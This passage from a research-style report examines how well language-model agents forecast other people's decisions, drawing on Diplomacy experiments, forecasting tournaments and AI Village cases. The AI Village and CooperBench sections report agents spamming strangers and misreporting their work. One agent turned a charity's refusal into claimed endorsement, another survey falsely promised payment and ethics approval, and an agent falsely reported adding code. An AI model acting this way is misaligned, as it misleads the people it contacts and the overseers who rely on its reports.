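| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
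| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

On movement phases, a crude rule that carried out the agent's orders and left everyone else's units in place was right 1.9% of the time. No model given only the agent's orders did better.

Exact match understates how well the models predict, because one misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate human players. It predicted 47.5% of individual orders correctly, but got one player's complete set of orders right only 23.5% of the time. If it did equally well on each of six players independently, it would get all six sets right about once in 6,000 tries. A forecaster can do somewhat better than that on the board itself, because different orders can lead to the same board. For example, an army stays put whether it holds its position or its attack fails. On a measure that scores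 units one by one, Qwen3-8B fell only from 97.7 to 84.3 out of 100. But copying the current board scores 81.5, so even by this measure the model predicted few of the changes.

### Why the market forecasts suffered less

Accuracy fell much less in Polymarket, partly because of how the researchers chose the test cases. Three quarters of the test hours began with an order from the agent worth at least a tenth of the market's trading over the previous day. An order that large may move the price by itself, leaving the other traders less influence over it. Knowing the others' orders improved Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by only about one percentage point in those hours, compared with about 22 points in the remaining hours, when the agent did nothing.

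The hidden offers limit accuracy even when the model knows everyone's orders, so withholding those orders can reduce it less. Choosing among three directions is also much easier than describing a whole board. Qwen3-8B's drops of 44 points in Diplomacy and 5 in Polymarket are therefore not directly comparable. The comparison between active and idle hours is more informative because the task and the measure stay the same. It suggests that not knowing what others will do reduces accuracy most when they, rather than the agent, determine the outcome.

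### Data, history and guesses about the others

With more training data, the models learned how the game works but little about what the other players would do. On movement phases, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 320,000 examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's exact-match score from 11.3% to 77.0% when it was given every player's orders, but only from 0.8% to 1.9% when it was given just the agent's. Increasing model size didn't help much either. Across all phases, with just the agent's orders, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 20.5% and one with 8 billion scored 20.8%.

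Seeing earlier phases of the game helped a little. With one previous phase, GPT-6-Sol improved from 7.5% to 11.9%, and a separately trained Qwen3-1.7B improved from 19.9% to 22.2%. Adding more history didn't help further, and GPT-6-Luna got worse. In movement phases, every model stayed below 2% however much history it had.

Ni and colleagues also tested games in which players negotiate, and showed the models the messages the agent had sent or received in that phase. The trained Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.3% without the messages and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol rose from 8.9% to 11.1%, but it also rose to 10.2% when the researchers blanked out the text, so the content of the messages contributed little. In 44% of these cases there were no messages, and Diplomacy players can lie.

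Asking the models to write down the other players' orders before forecasting the board raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.8% to 22.9% and GPT-6-Sol's from 7.5% to 11.9%. When the rules program worked out the board from Sol's predicted orders, Sol's score rose to 17.1%, so some of its errors came from misapplying the rules. Sol predicted only 20.7% of the other players' orders correctly, less than the 22.6% it would have got by always guessing each unit's most common order. Qwen3-8B predicted 30.7% correctly.

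Predicting a partner's next action can make an agent perform worse. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a robot and a simulated human who shared household tasks but couldn't message each other. Telling each model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort for every model. The instruction to predict also described the partner's tools, so the extra text may have caused some of the drop in success.

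### Plans that looked better than they were

An agent could use a language model to try out a plan before acting on it. Ni and colleagues tested this in Diplomacy, where the rules program can show how a plan would turn out. DipNet chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. From 500 starting positions, it succeeded in 65.0% of real games.

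The agent then played from the same positions in a game simulated by a language model, which received only the agent's orders and predicted how the board would change.

| Language model | Success inside the model | Success when the same orders met real opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |

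The replay was a harsh test because the agent had to give the orders it had chosen for imaginary boards, even after the real board had diverged from them, and any order that had become illegal had no effect. A sensible agent would look at the board and change its plan. But for three of the four models, the imagined success rate was still higher than the 65% the same policy achieved when it could see the real board at every phase.

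Most of the overestimate disappeared when the language model also received the opponents' orders. The agent then succeeded 55.6% of the time inside Qwen3-8B and 50.6% of the time when its orders were replayed. More training data may also help, but it didn't remove the problem. On a different set of games, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples and given only the agent's orders classified 72.5% as successful, while 62.9% of real games from the same positions were successful.

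One possible cause is that the language model produces a single likely board at each phase instead of several possible ones. Suppose the agent has a 7% chance in every phase of losing a centre that it can't win back. In each phase, it most likely loses no such centre, so the imagined game ends in success. But the chance of getting through all ten phases without such a loss is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. A booking agent would make the same mistake if it assumed that everyone would agree because each person probably would. Ni and colleagues recommend planning for a range of actions the others might take.

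### Picking the highest estimate

The researchers also let the agent choose among several sets of orders in each movement phase. A language model forecast the board after each set, and the agent picked the one with the highest value, which depended mainly on how many supply centres it would own. When the model's input included the opponents' orders, the agent gained more centres as it considered more candidates. With ten candidates, the Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples was nearly as useful as the rules program. When that model's input included only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the gain the model predicted for the chosen set kept growing, but the real gain didn't.

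This can happen even when a forecaster is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average. Suppose every hall has a 0.5 chance of accepting a booking, and the agent is equally likely to estimate each hall's chance as 0.3 or 0.7. Its estimates are correct on average, but it always approaches the hall with the highest estimate.

| Halls compared | Average estimate for the chosen hall | Actual chance that it accepts |
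|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The more halls the agent compares, the more likely it is to overestimate at least one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

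Real options differ in value, so choosing the highest estimate usually does some good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the options, and κ the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest of K estimates and their mean. For normally distributed estimates, κ is about 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. Then

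real gain from choosing the highest estimate = h² × σ × κ

exaggeration = (1 − h²) × σ × κ, plus any error common to all the options.

When h² is close to 1, nearly all of the predicted gain is realized. When it is close to 0, comparing more options raises the predicted gain but hardly changes the actual gain. For Ni and colleagues' agent, h² was apparently close to 1 when the language model was given everyone's orders and close to 0 when it was given only the agent's.

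Another of their experiments suggests where the misleading differences come from. They changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the real next board. Given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases, compared with 29.4% when it was also given the other players' orders. Its predictions seem to have been based on different opponent behaviour for each candidate set of orders. The agent may therefore have picked the orders whose prediction happened to include the most helpful opponent behaviour.

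The problem can also arise outside games. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe it for self-driving cars that plan by predicting the results of possible manoeuvres. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme for matching refugees to cities in which no assignment method could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation method, which relies on a model's predictions, still showed employment gains of around 60%.

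Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move less reliable estimates further towards a typical value. In the halls example, the estimates contain no information, so the agent should move them all the way to 0.5. To make this adjustment, the agent needs to know how reliable the estimates are for the kind of option it will choose. Bastani and colleagues show that a model can be accurate and well calibrated on past decisions and still exaggerate the benefits of new ones, because the new decisions can be concentrated in cases where its small errors become large.

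### How much of the error was avoidable?

Even an ideal forecaster would do worse without the other players' orders, so the fall from 65.1% to 20.8% doesn't show how badly Qwen3-8B judges people. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes irreducible noise or ambiguity in a task from a model's lack of knowledge, which more data or computation could in principle reduce. Which kind of uncertainty a forecaster faces depends on what it could find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people usually treat as random but could predict better than chance if they knew the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, once Germany has written its orders, France is uncertain about them only because it can't read them.

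Ni and colleagues didn't measure how predictable their human players were, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 44-point drop was avoidable, but some of it was. When DipNet predicted the other players' orders and the rules program resolved them, the exact-match score was 24.7%, about four points above Qwen3-8B's. DipNet, which had learned from far more human games, also got 45.9% of individual orders right, compared with 30.7% for Qwen3-8B. Unpredictability doesn't justify the optimism about plans either, because a forecaster can learn how often such plans succeed without knowing what the opponents will do.

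*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating chance from error. It used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. The researchers could restart a saved game with different random numbers to see how much its future varied. They scored 11 language models on a scale from 0, the level of simple reference forecasts, to 100, an estimated ceiling for a forecaster that knows everything about the game except its future random events. Claude Opus 5 did best with 29. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 by itself. With tools and a manual on the game, it scored 51 without seeing any more of the world it was forecasting, so much of its original shortfall was avoidable.

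The overall score also covers inferring hidden traits and predicting the effects of changes to the game, where the help mattered most. When forecasters could see reports on every civilisation, the assisted Sol reached 55% of the ceiling on quantities such as the size of an economy or army, barely ahead of an unassisted GLM-5.3 at 53%. It scored 20% on events such as the capture of a city, no better than without help. The remaining gap to the ceiling may be partly due to hidden information, which the ceiling assumes a forecaster has. The civilisations in Freeciv follow programmed policies, so these results don't show how predictable people are.

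### Fixed opponents and missing self-forecasts

In Ni and colleagues' planning tests, every opponent used the same version of DipNet, which always played its preferred orders and did not adapt to the agent as people do. An agent that does well against one kind of opponent may do badly against another. DORA, a program described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), learned without human data and achieved superhuman results in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it played poorly with agents other than itself in the seven-player game. The two Qwen3 models had trained on human games before facing DipNet, and that mismatch may account for some of their errors.

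The two GPT-6 models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might have done better with more reasoning. In Diplomacy, each model predicted a single board without giving probabilities, so the exact-match results measure accuracy but not calibration. In Polymarket, the models gave a range of possible price changes. The GPT-6 models' ranges scored worse than always predicting no change, even when the models were given every trader's orders.

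Ni and colleagues also gave the models the agent's own actions in both versions of the task, so they didn't test whether a model can forecast what it will do itself. Yui (2026), an AI agent, tried to compare forecasts about itself with forecasts about others in *I Predicted My Own Drift (and Got It Mostly Wrong)*, a March blog post that logged seven forecasts made over four days. By its own count, the agent was right about both technical questions, wrong about all three concerning other agents on a social site, and right about neither of the two concerning itself. Seven forecasts that an agent chose and scored itself can't establish anything about agents in general. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five technical and social forecasts, both would still have been technical one time in ten. The questions also differed in difficulty. One technical forecast was that the numbers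 in the agent's own paper would still be correct, which it could check before predicting, while one social forecast was that a particular agent would reply within 48 hours. The categories also overlap. One forecast about itself was that one of its blog posts would get more views than another, which depends on readers, and the result was still pending. The other was that a tool it had built would shrink its stored memories by 40%, which is also a technical question. The tool had reached 30% when the agent got distracted, and it never finished the run.

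## How well do models forecast other people's decisions?

The models that Ni and colleagues tested were poor at predicting what other Diplomacy players would do. That result doesn't mean language models are bad at predicting people in general, since the best AI forecasters now seem to be about as accurate as professional human forecasters on public events, many of which depend on someone's decision.

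### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. The summer 2026 contest ended in a statistical tie, with a team of ten professionals leading a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On Metaculus's scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

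The two teams may differ in skill despite the tie, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot. The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and an agent that books halls may forecast more like an average bot than a winning one.

Other comparisons support this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models probably now match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on that benchmark. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

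Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that models match superforecasters. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, says models haven't done as well in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In one case, superforecasters barely changed their forecast because the Federal Reserve had given no actual signal, and they were right. This objection doesn't apply to questions without a market price, such as whether a hall's manager will accept a booking.

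A tie with professionals also doesn't mean that either side predicts decisions well. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy, so we can only judge forecasters against one another.

### How many of the questions turn on a decision?

Only some of Metaculus's questions are about people's decisions. The spring 2026 contest included a question on whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March, which was up to the company, and another on how March would rank among the warmest on record.

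Bench to the Future 2, a test introduced by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gives a better idea of the share. It has 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. About 23% concerned regulation and policy, 13% the US government, 11% international security and diplomacy, and 10% court cases and investigations. So perhaps 57% depended mainly on what officials, judges or governments decided. This estimate is rough because a question's topic doesn't always show whether the outcome depends on a decision. Questions about markets and elections depend on many people's choices, and a few questions, such as those about extreme weather, don't depend on human choices at all.

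The models had finished training before the events happened, and they researched each question in a frozen collection of about 10,000 web pages, so they couldn't look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models tested, with a Brier score of 0.131. The published breakdown of the scores implies that always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.20. Opus was also well calibrated, with a miscalibration term of 0.005, equivalent to its probabilities being consistently off by about seven percentage points.

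Models did much worse when forecasting their own coding than when forecasting public events. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.34, worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by always stating the base rate. GPT and Gemini models also beat the base rate on public events but not on their own coding. The studies used different versions of the models, and the forecasters of public events could do much more research. Still, the results count against the idea that models always forecast what they control better than what others decide.

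### Crowds are easier than individuals

Models can also predict what large groups of people will choose. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked models and people which project in each pair would raise more money. Both groups read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and made their predictions before fundraising closed.

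| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't (p = 0.001). The models did slightly worse on a second set of 26 projects. The managers were better at spotting the biggest successes than their correlation suggests. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks.

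Csaszar and colleagues tested only whether models could put projects in order, so the results don't show whether the models would be well calibrated.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments had measured 476 effects, such as how much a message shifted people's answers. GPT-4 simulated participants' responses with and without the message or other change being tested. The effects it predicted correlated 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Nature later published a version of the study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the study suggests models can predict the results of many such experiments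 surprisingly well.

A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, because tripling all of GPT-4's predictions would have left the correlation unchanged. An agent deciding whether a deposit is worth $200 needs to know how much it would raise the chance of a yes, not just that it would help more than a polite email.

These studies are also about averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. Predicting one person is harder, as it was for the students who forecast what a roommate would do. Researchers have tried to build "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which the twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they imitated and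 identified five systematic distortions.

Models can also misjudge groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers seem nearly universal. A booking agent with the same tendency might correctly judge that hotels are more likely than church halls to host a party, but wrongly conclude that hotels always will and church halls never will.

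### Misreading motives

To learn why forecasts fail, Liptay and colleagues also had expert human forecasters review 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. Some were its least accurate overall, and others were those that did worst compared with a better forecasting agent the researchers had built. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of the 130. They judged most of the others to be good forecasts, so many of those misses may have been due to bad luck or missing information.

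Some of the 24 errors were general forecasting mistakes, such as relying on a base rate after the process behind it had been disrupted. In others, Opus misjudged what political or business leaders stood to gain, or whether they would do what they had said.

One question was whether a Nigerian university lecturers' union would call a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union was already holding a two-week warning strike. Its president had said that the next phase would be "total", but also that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do next. Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike. It had noted the planned meeting during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. The better agent put the chance at 30%, partly because negotiations had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended its strike and later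 signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise.

The other case was about whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste-reduction bill. The bill had repeatedly reached the agenda without a vote, and Opus gave it a 30% chance. The house passed it 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit, which had given the government a strong reason to act. Opus had run 17 searches about the bill, but none mentioned the summit or the climate. In a second run it found the connection but still forecast only 35%, while the better agent forecast 70%.

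Opus gave too much weight to the union's threat and too little to the finance minister's statement that the bill was a priority. Telling a model to distrust what leaders say might therefore have improved the union forecast but worsened the one about the bill. Asking what each side wanted and what it would lose by waiting would probably have helped more.

The better agent gave much more attention than Opus to how it might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent features of its reasoning on 38% of questions, compared with 10% for Opus. But the researchers had given its written explanations a set structure, which may explain some of the difference. Thinking of reasons for failure did not help the lawyers who forecast their own cases.

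One reason to be cautious about these findings is that the researchers work for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, and the better agent is their own. They chose cases where it did much better than Opus, which shows it in a good light. Another reason is that most of the questions were about politics, policy or economics, which helps explain why many of the errors concerned leaders' motives.

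### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Models may also predict that people will behave more rationally than they do. An agent that made this error would predict that a manager with an empty hall will accept any profitable booking, but the manager might refuse because the last staff party stained the carpet, or might forget to reply.

Opus made a different kind of mistake in the two cases. It is rational for a union to threaten a total strike to get a better offer, and for politicians to pass a popular climate bill just before a climate summit. Opus would probably have done better on both questions if it had assumed that leaders were pursuing their interests sensibly.

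A model can also fail to work out what a rational person would do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play simple games against an opponent who was one of two types. When the prompt described how each type played, the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. In a harder version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the models had to work out how a rational player with those payoffs would behave and compare that with the opponent's moves. Accuracy fell below 65%, and in some cases was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

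### Knowing what someone will do and acting on it

An agent may have better information about another player than its stated forecast suggests. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, from the models' internal activity just before each move. In four of five comparisons, the classifiers were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

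The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best move given the information decoded from its internal activity. These moves would have beaten the model's actual play in about 95% of the repeated games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The models also didn't fully use the forecasts they stated in words. Putting the decoded information into the prompt changed their moves considerably but didn't reliably improve their results.

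The 95% figure is less surprising because the opponents in these games played each move with a fixed probability, so a player could estimate their strategy just by counting past moves. A classifier that saw only the information in the prompt did almost as well on this question as one that read the model's activity. The result may therefore show only that the models played worse than someone who counts moves and responds sensibly. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, and they are much weaker than the best current models.

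A booking agent could have the same problem. It might correctly judge that a manager is unlikely to accept and still wait four days for the reply before trying anywhere else, leaving the party without a hall.

### From onlooker to participant

In the tournaments, the models forecast decisions they had no part in. The Brazilian deputies didn't know that Opus was forecasting their vote, and Opus had no goal that depended on the bill passing. An agent working on a task takes part in the events it forecasts, and there are at least three reasons why skill at forecasting from the outside may not carry over.

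A participant's actions change what other people decide. Suppose a manager accepts 80% of requests that come with a deposit and 40% of those that don't, and half of all requests include one. An onlooker who gives every request a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated. But an agent that relies on this figure and offers no deposit will overestimate its chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, and the figure doesn't show that a deposit would help.

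Researchers have only partly tested how well models forecast other people's decisions. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a model can predict how a change affects a group's average response, which is similar to predicting how people will react to an agent's action. In the Diplomacy experiments, models received the agent's own orders but still couldn't predict the opponents well. Csaszar and colleagues note that their tournament didn't cover competitors' reactions to a decision or outcomes that depend partly on how well the forecaster carries out its own plan, and a booking usually involves both.

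Wanting a particular outcome may also bias the forecast. The lawyers were too optimistic about cases they were trying to win, and language models predict better behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. Neither finding shows that an agent which wants a hall overestimates the manager's chance of saying yes. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same facts twice, once as the agent making the request and once as a bystander, and comparing its forecasts. None of the studies here did this.

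The last reason is that small private decisions leave few records. Opus could search thousands of pages about a strike or a bill, including reports of how similar disputes had ended, but an agent may find nothing about how often a particular manager accepts a staff party on a Friday.

The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. When Liptay and colleagues gave Opus ready-made research summaries instead of letting it search, its Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, so the available information affects accuracy. But the models in the Kickstarter tournament did well with only a short summary of each project, perhaps because they had learned from many similar projects during training. They may have learned something equally useful about hall managers in general. Neither study tested forecasts of a single private person's reply to a request, which is what a booking agent most often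 needs.

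## What happens when an agent's plan needs other people?

Agents already send real requests to strangers, suppliers and customers, so we can look at how their plans turn out. But a failed plan doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad. An agent that gives a hall's manager a 0.6 chance of accepting its request should expect a refusal four times in ten. The manager may also refuse because the agent's email left out the date, or never reply because the agent got the address wrong. A failure is evidence about forecasting only if the agent misjudged other people, rather than doing its own part or explaining itself badly.

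The most detailed cases come from the AI Village, the project whose agents organised the San Francisco event. In its review of 2025, the project calls these cases existence proofs, meaning that they show agents can behave in a certain way but not how often they do. It also reports that its late-2025 agents did much better than those from earlier in the year, and stronger models have appeared since.

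### Thank-you emails to strangers

In the week of Christmas 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Several agents decided to email thank-you notes to strangers, many of them well-known programmers.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed one of these emails from the project's logs. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported finding an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Over the next six minutes it typed the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, then sent the email. It declared the act complete after checking that it had clicked "Send", that Gmail had shown a confirmation and that its Sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. Pike wrote in a public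 post that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

Opus carried out its own steps almost perfectly. But the goal was for Pike to appreciate the email, and Opus counted the act as done without waiting to see whether he did. GPT-5.2 told a teaching charity that no reply was needed, which made the confirmation it was supposed to collect less likely to arrive.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, with one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. The agents reportedly took this reply as validation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account and no other source mentions the reply, so the details may be wrong. If the account is roughly right, the agents had far more unanswered acts than thanks to learn from.

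According to the same account, two programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, were complaining by 18:10 on Christmas Day. That would mean Opus emailed Pike after others had told it to stop. However, Opus's log shows that it emailed van Rossum at 18:28, so the 18:10 time is probably wrong. The organisers' review confirms that some recipients regarded the emails as spam.

The main mistake was failing to anticipate how people would react, and the organisers partly shared it. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that the reception had been more negative than the team would have predicted. The team then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. The logs that Willison published contain no estimate of how likely Pike was to welcome the message. Opus seems to have considered only whether the message had been sent, which it could check in its Sent folder.

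### A refusal that became an endorsement

A few weeks earlier, agents working to reduce global poverty had misread a decision that somebody had already made. They had built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how the Claude agents promoted it to charities. Across this goal and a later one about a puzzle game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

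One charity, Heifer International, replied to two agents separately and turned the tool down both times. Opus 4.1 correctly understood its reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents that this was validation and "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the supposed social proof.

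Sonnet misread Heifer's reply, and the agents then misled other charities about it. This wasn't a forecasting error, because Heifer had already replied, but it could easily spoil later forecasts. An agent that wrongly believes one charity has adopted its tool will probably expect too much interest from the next.

Agents can also spend so much effort on what they control that they neglect the people they need. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. The agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they put more effort into building ways to verify donations than into reaching donors. This was partly excusable because by then they had rules against contacting strangers, but Kozobarich argues that even within those rules they treated a lack of proof as the main obstacle.

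### An experiment without its experimental condition

Between July and September 2025, the organisers gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how much people trust AI recommendations. According to AI Village's *Research Robots*, Opus 4.1 wanted 126 participants and 90 experimental conditions, and Sonnet 3.7 made up rooms and time slots for the sessions. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, who works on the project, recalls that the agents thought they had researchers, money for participants and an ethics board.

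The organisers intervened because they worried that the agents would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they didn't have. The AI Village publishes its agents' work, so the agents couldn't have kept answers confidential however carefully they behaved. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, another account written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds that the agents then removed the promise of confidentiality and warned participants that their answers would be public. GPT-5 had built a separate survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review, but never sent it to anyone.

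The promise of confidentiality was false because the agents had misunderstood their own situation, not because they had mispredicted what participants would do. A booking agent would make a similar mistake if it offered a deposit from an account that didn't exist.

Recruitment was harder to get right because it needed both volunteers and a way to reach them. Sonnet 3.7 ran a large email campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter banned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other sites reportedly stopped the agents with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. In the end, 39 people took part.

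That is 87 fewer than the plan required, but it doesn't show that the agents overestimated people's willingness to help, because Opus had calculated 126 as the number the design needed, not as a forecast. We also can't tell from an email to an invented address whether a real person would have said yes. The bans are better evidence that the agents misjudged others, since the plan relied on platforms that didn't want automated accounts.

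The agents' worst mistake was that they never built the step to sort participants into groups, and it had nothing to do with other people. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents planned to use for the sorting. Without that step, the comparison they wanted to make would have been impossible even with all 126 participants.

### Guiding a customer who holds the tools

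It is hard to tell from these cases how much worse the agents did because they depended on other people, since nobody ran the same tasks without those people. Barres and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *τ²-bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents. In its telecom tasks, a simulated customer might have a phone that won't connect to the internet. In one version, the agent has all the tools and can change the phone's settings itself. In the other, the customer has some of the tools, and the agent has to explain what to press.

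Models did significantly worse when they had to guide the customer. The simulated customer wants a working phone, so the agent doesn't have to predict whether the customer will agree to help. The drop is mainly evidence about how well agents communicate and keep track of what the customer has done. Agents have since improved a lot at these tasks. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved nearly all of the telecom tasks.

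### Relying on a partner's word

GPT-5 did much worse when its partner was another agent with its own work to do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but often involve the same lines of code. The agents can message each other at any time, but each works on its own copy and can't see the other's changes. The researchers then merge the two copies, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

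Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. The single agent could read both descriptions, while each partner saw only its own, so part of the gap comes from having to pass on information, as most human teams also must.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and gave each a main cause.

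| Main cause | What happened | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it wasn't | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner couldn't check | 32% |
| Communication | The agents didn't share what they needed to, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

With only 50 runs, these shares are rough. The difference between expectation and commitment is just five runs and could easily be chance.

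Of the failures in CooperBench, expectation failures most resemble bad forecasts of others. But the partner in CooperBench had announced its plan, while the models in Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments struggled when the other players' orders were hidden. In one CooperBench run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where its code would go. The first agent still worked as though its partner's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

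Believing the partner isn't always safe either. In another run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. An agent forecasting the final result has to judge both what its partner intends to do and whether the partner will do it. The partner may be as unreliable about its own steps as the agents that abandoned their announced plans.

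Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but pairs that could communicate were not significantly more successful than pairs that couldn't. Messages did reduce conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in the very first turn, 29% of runs had conflicts, compared with 52% otherwise. But two features can still fail to work together even when the agents edit different lines. Similarly, two agents planning a party could agree that one will call halls and the other caterers, and still book them for different days.

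On 46 tasks from three of the task sets, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent adds another feature that can fail. If each feature worked independently with the same probability, the two-agent result would put that probability at about 0.83, and success rates would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other.

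### Running a café and a shop

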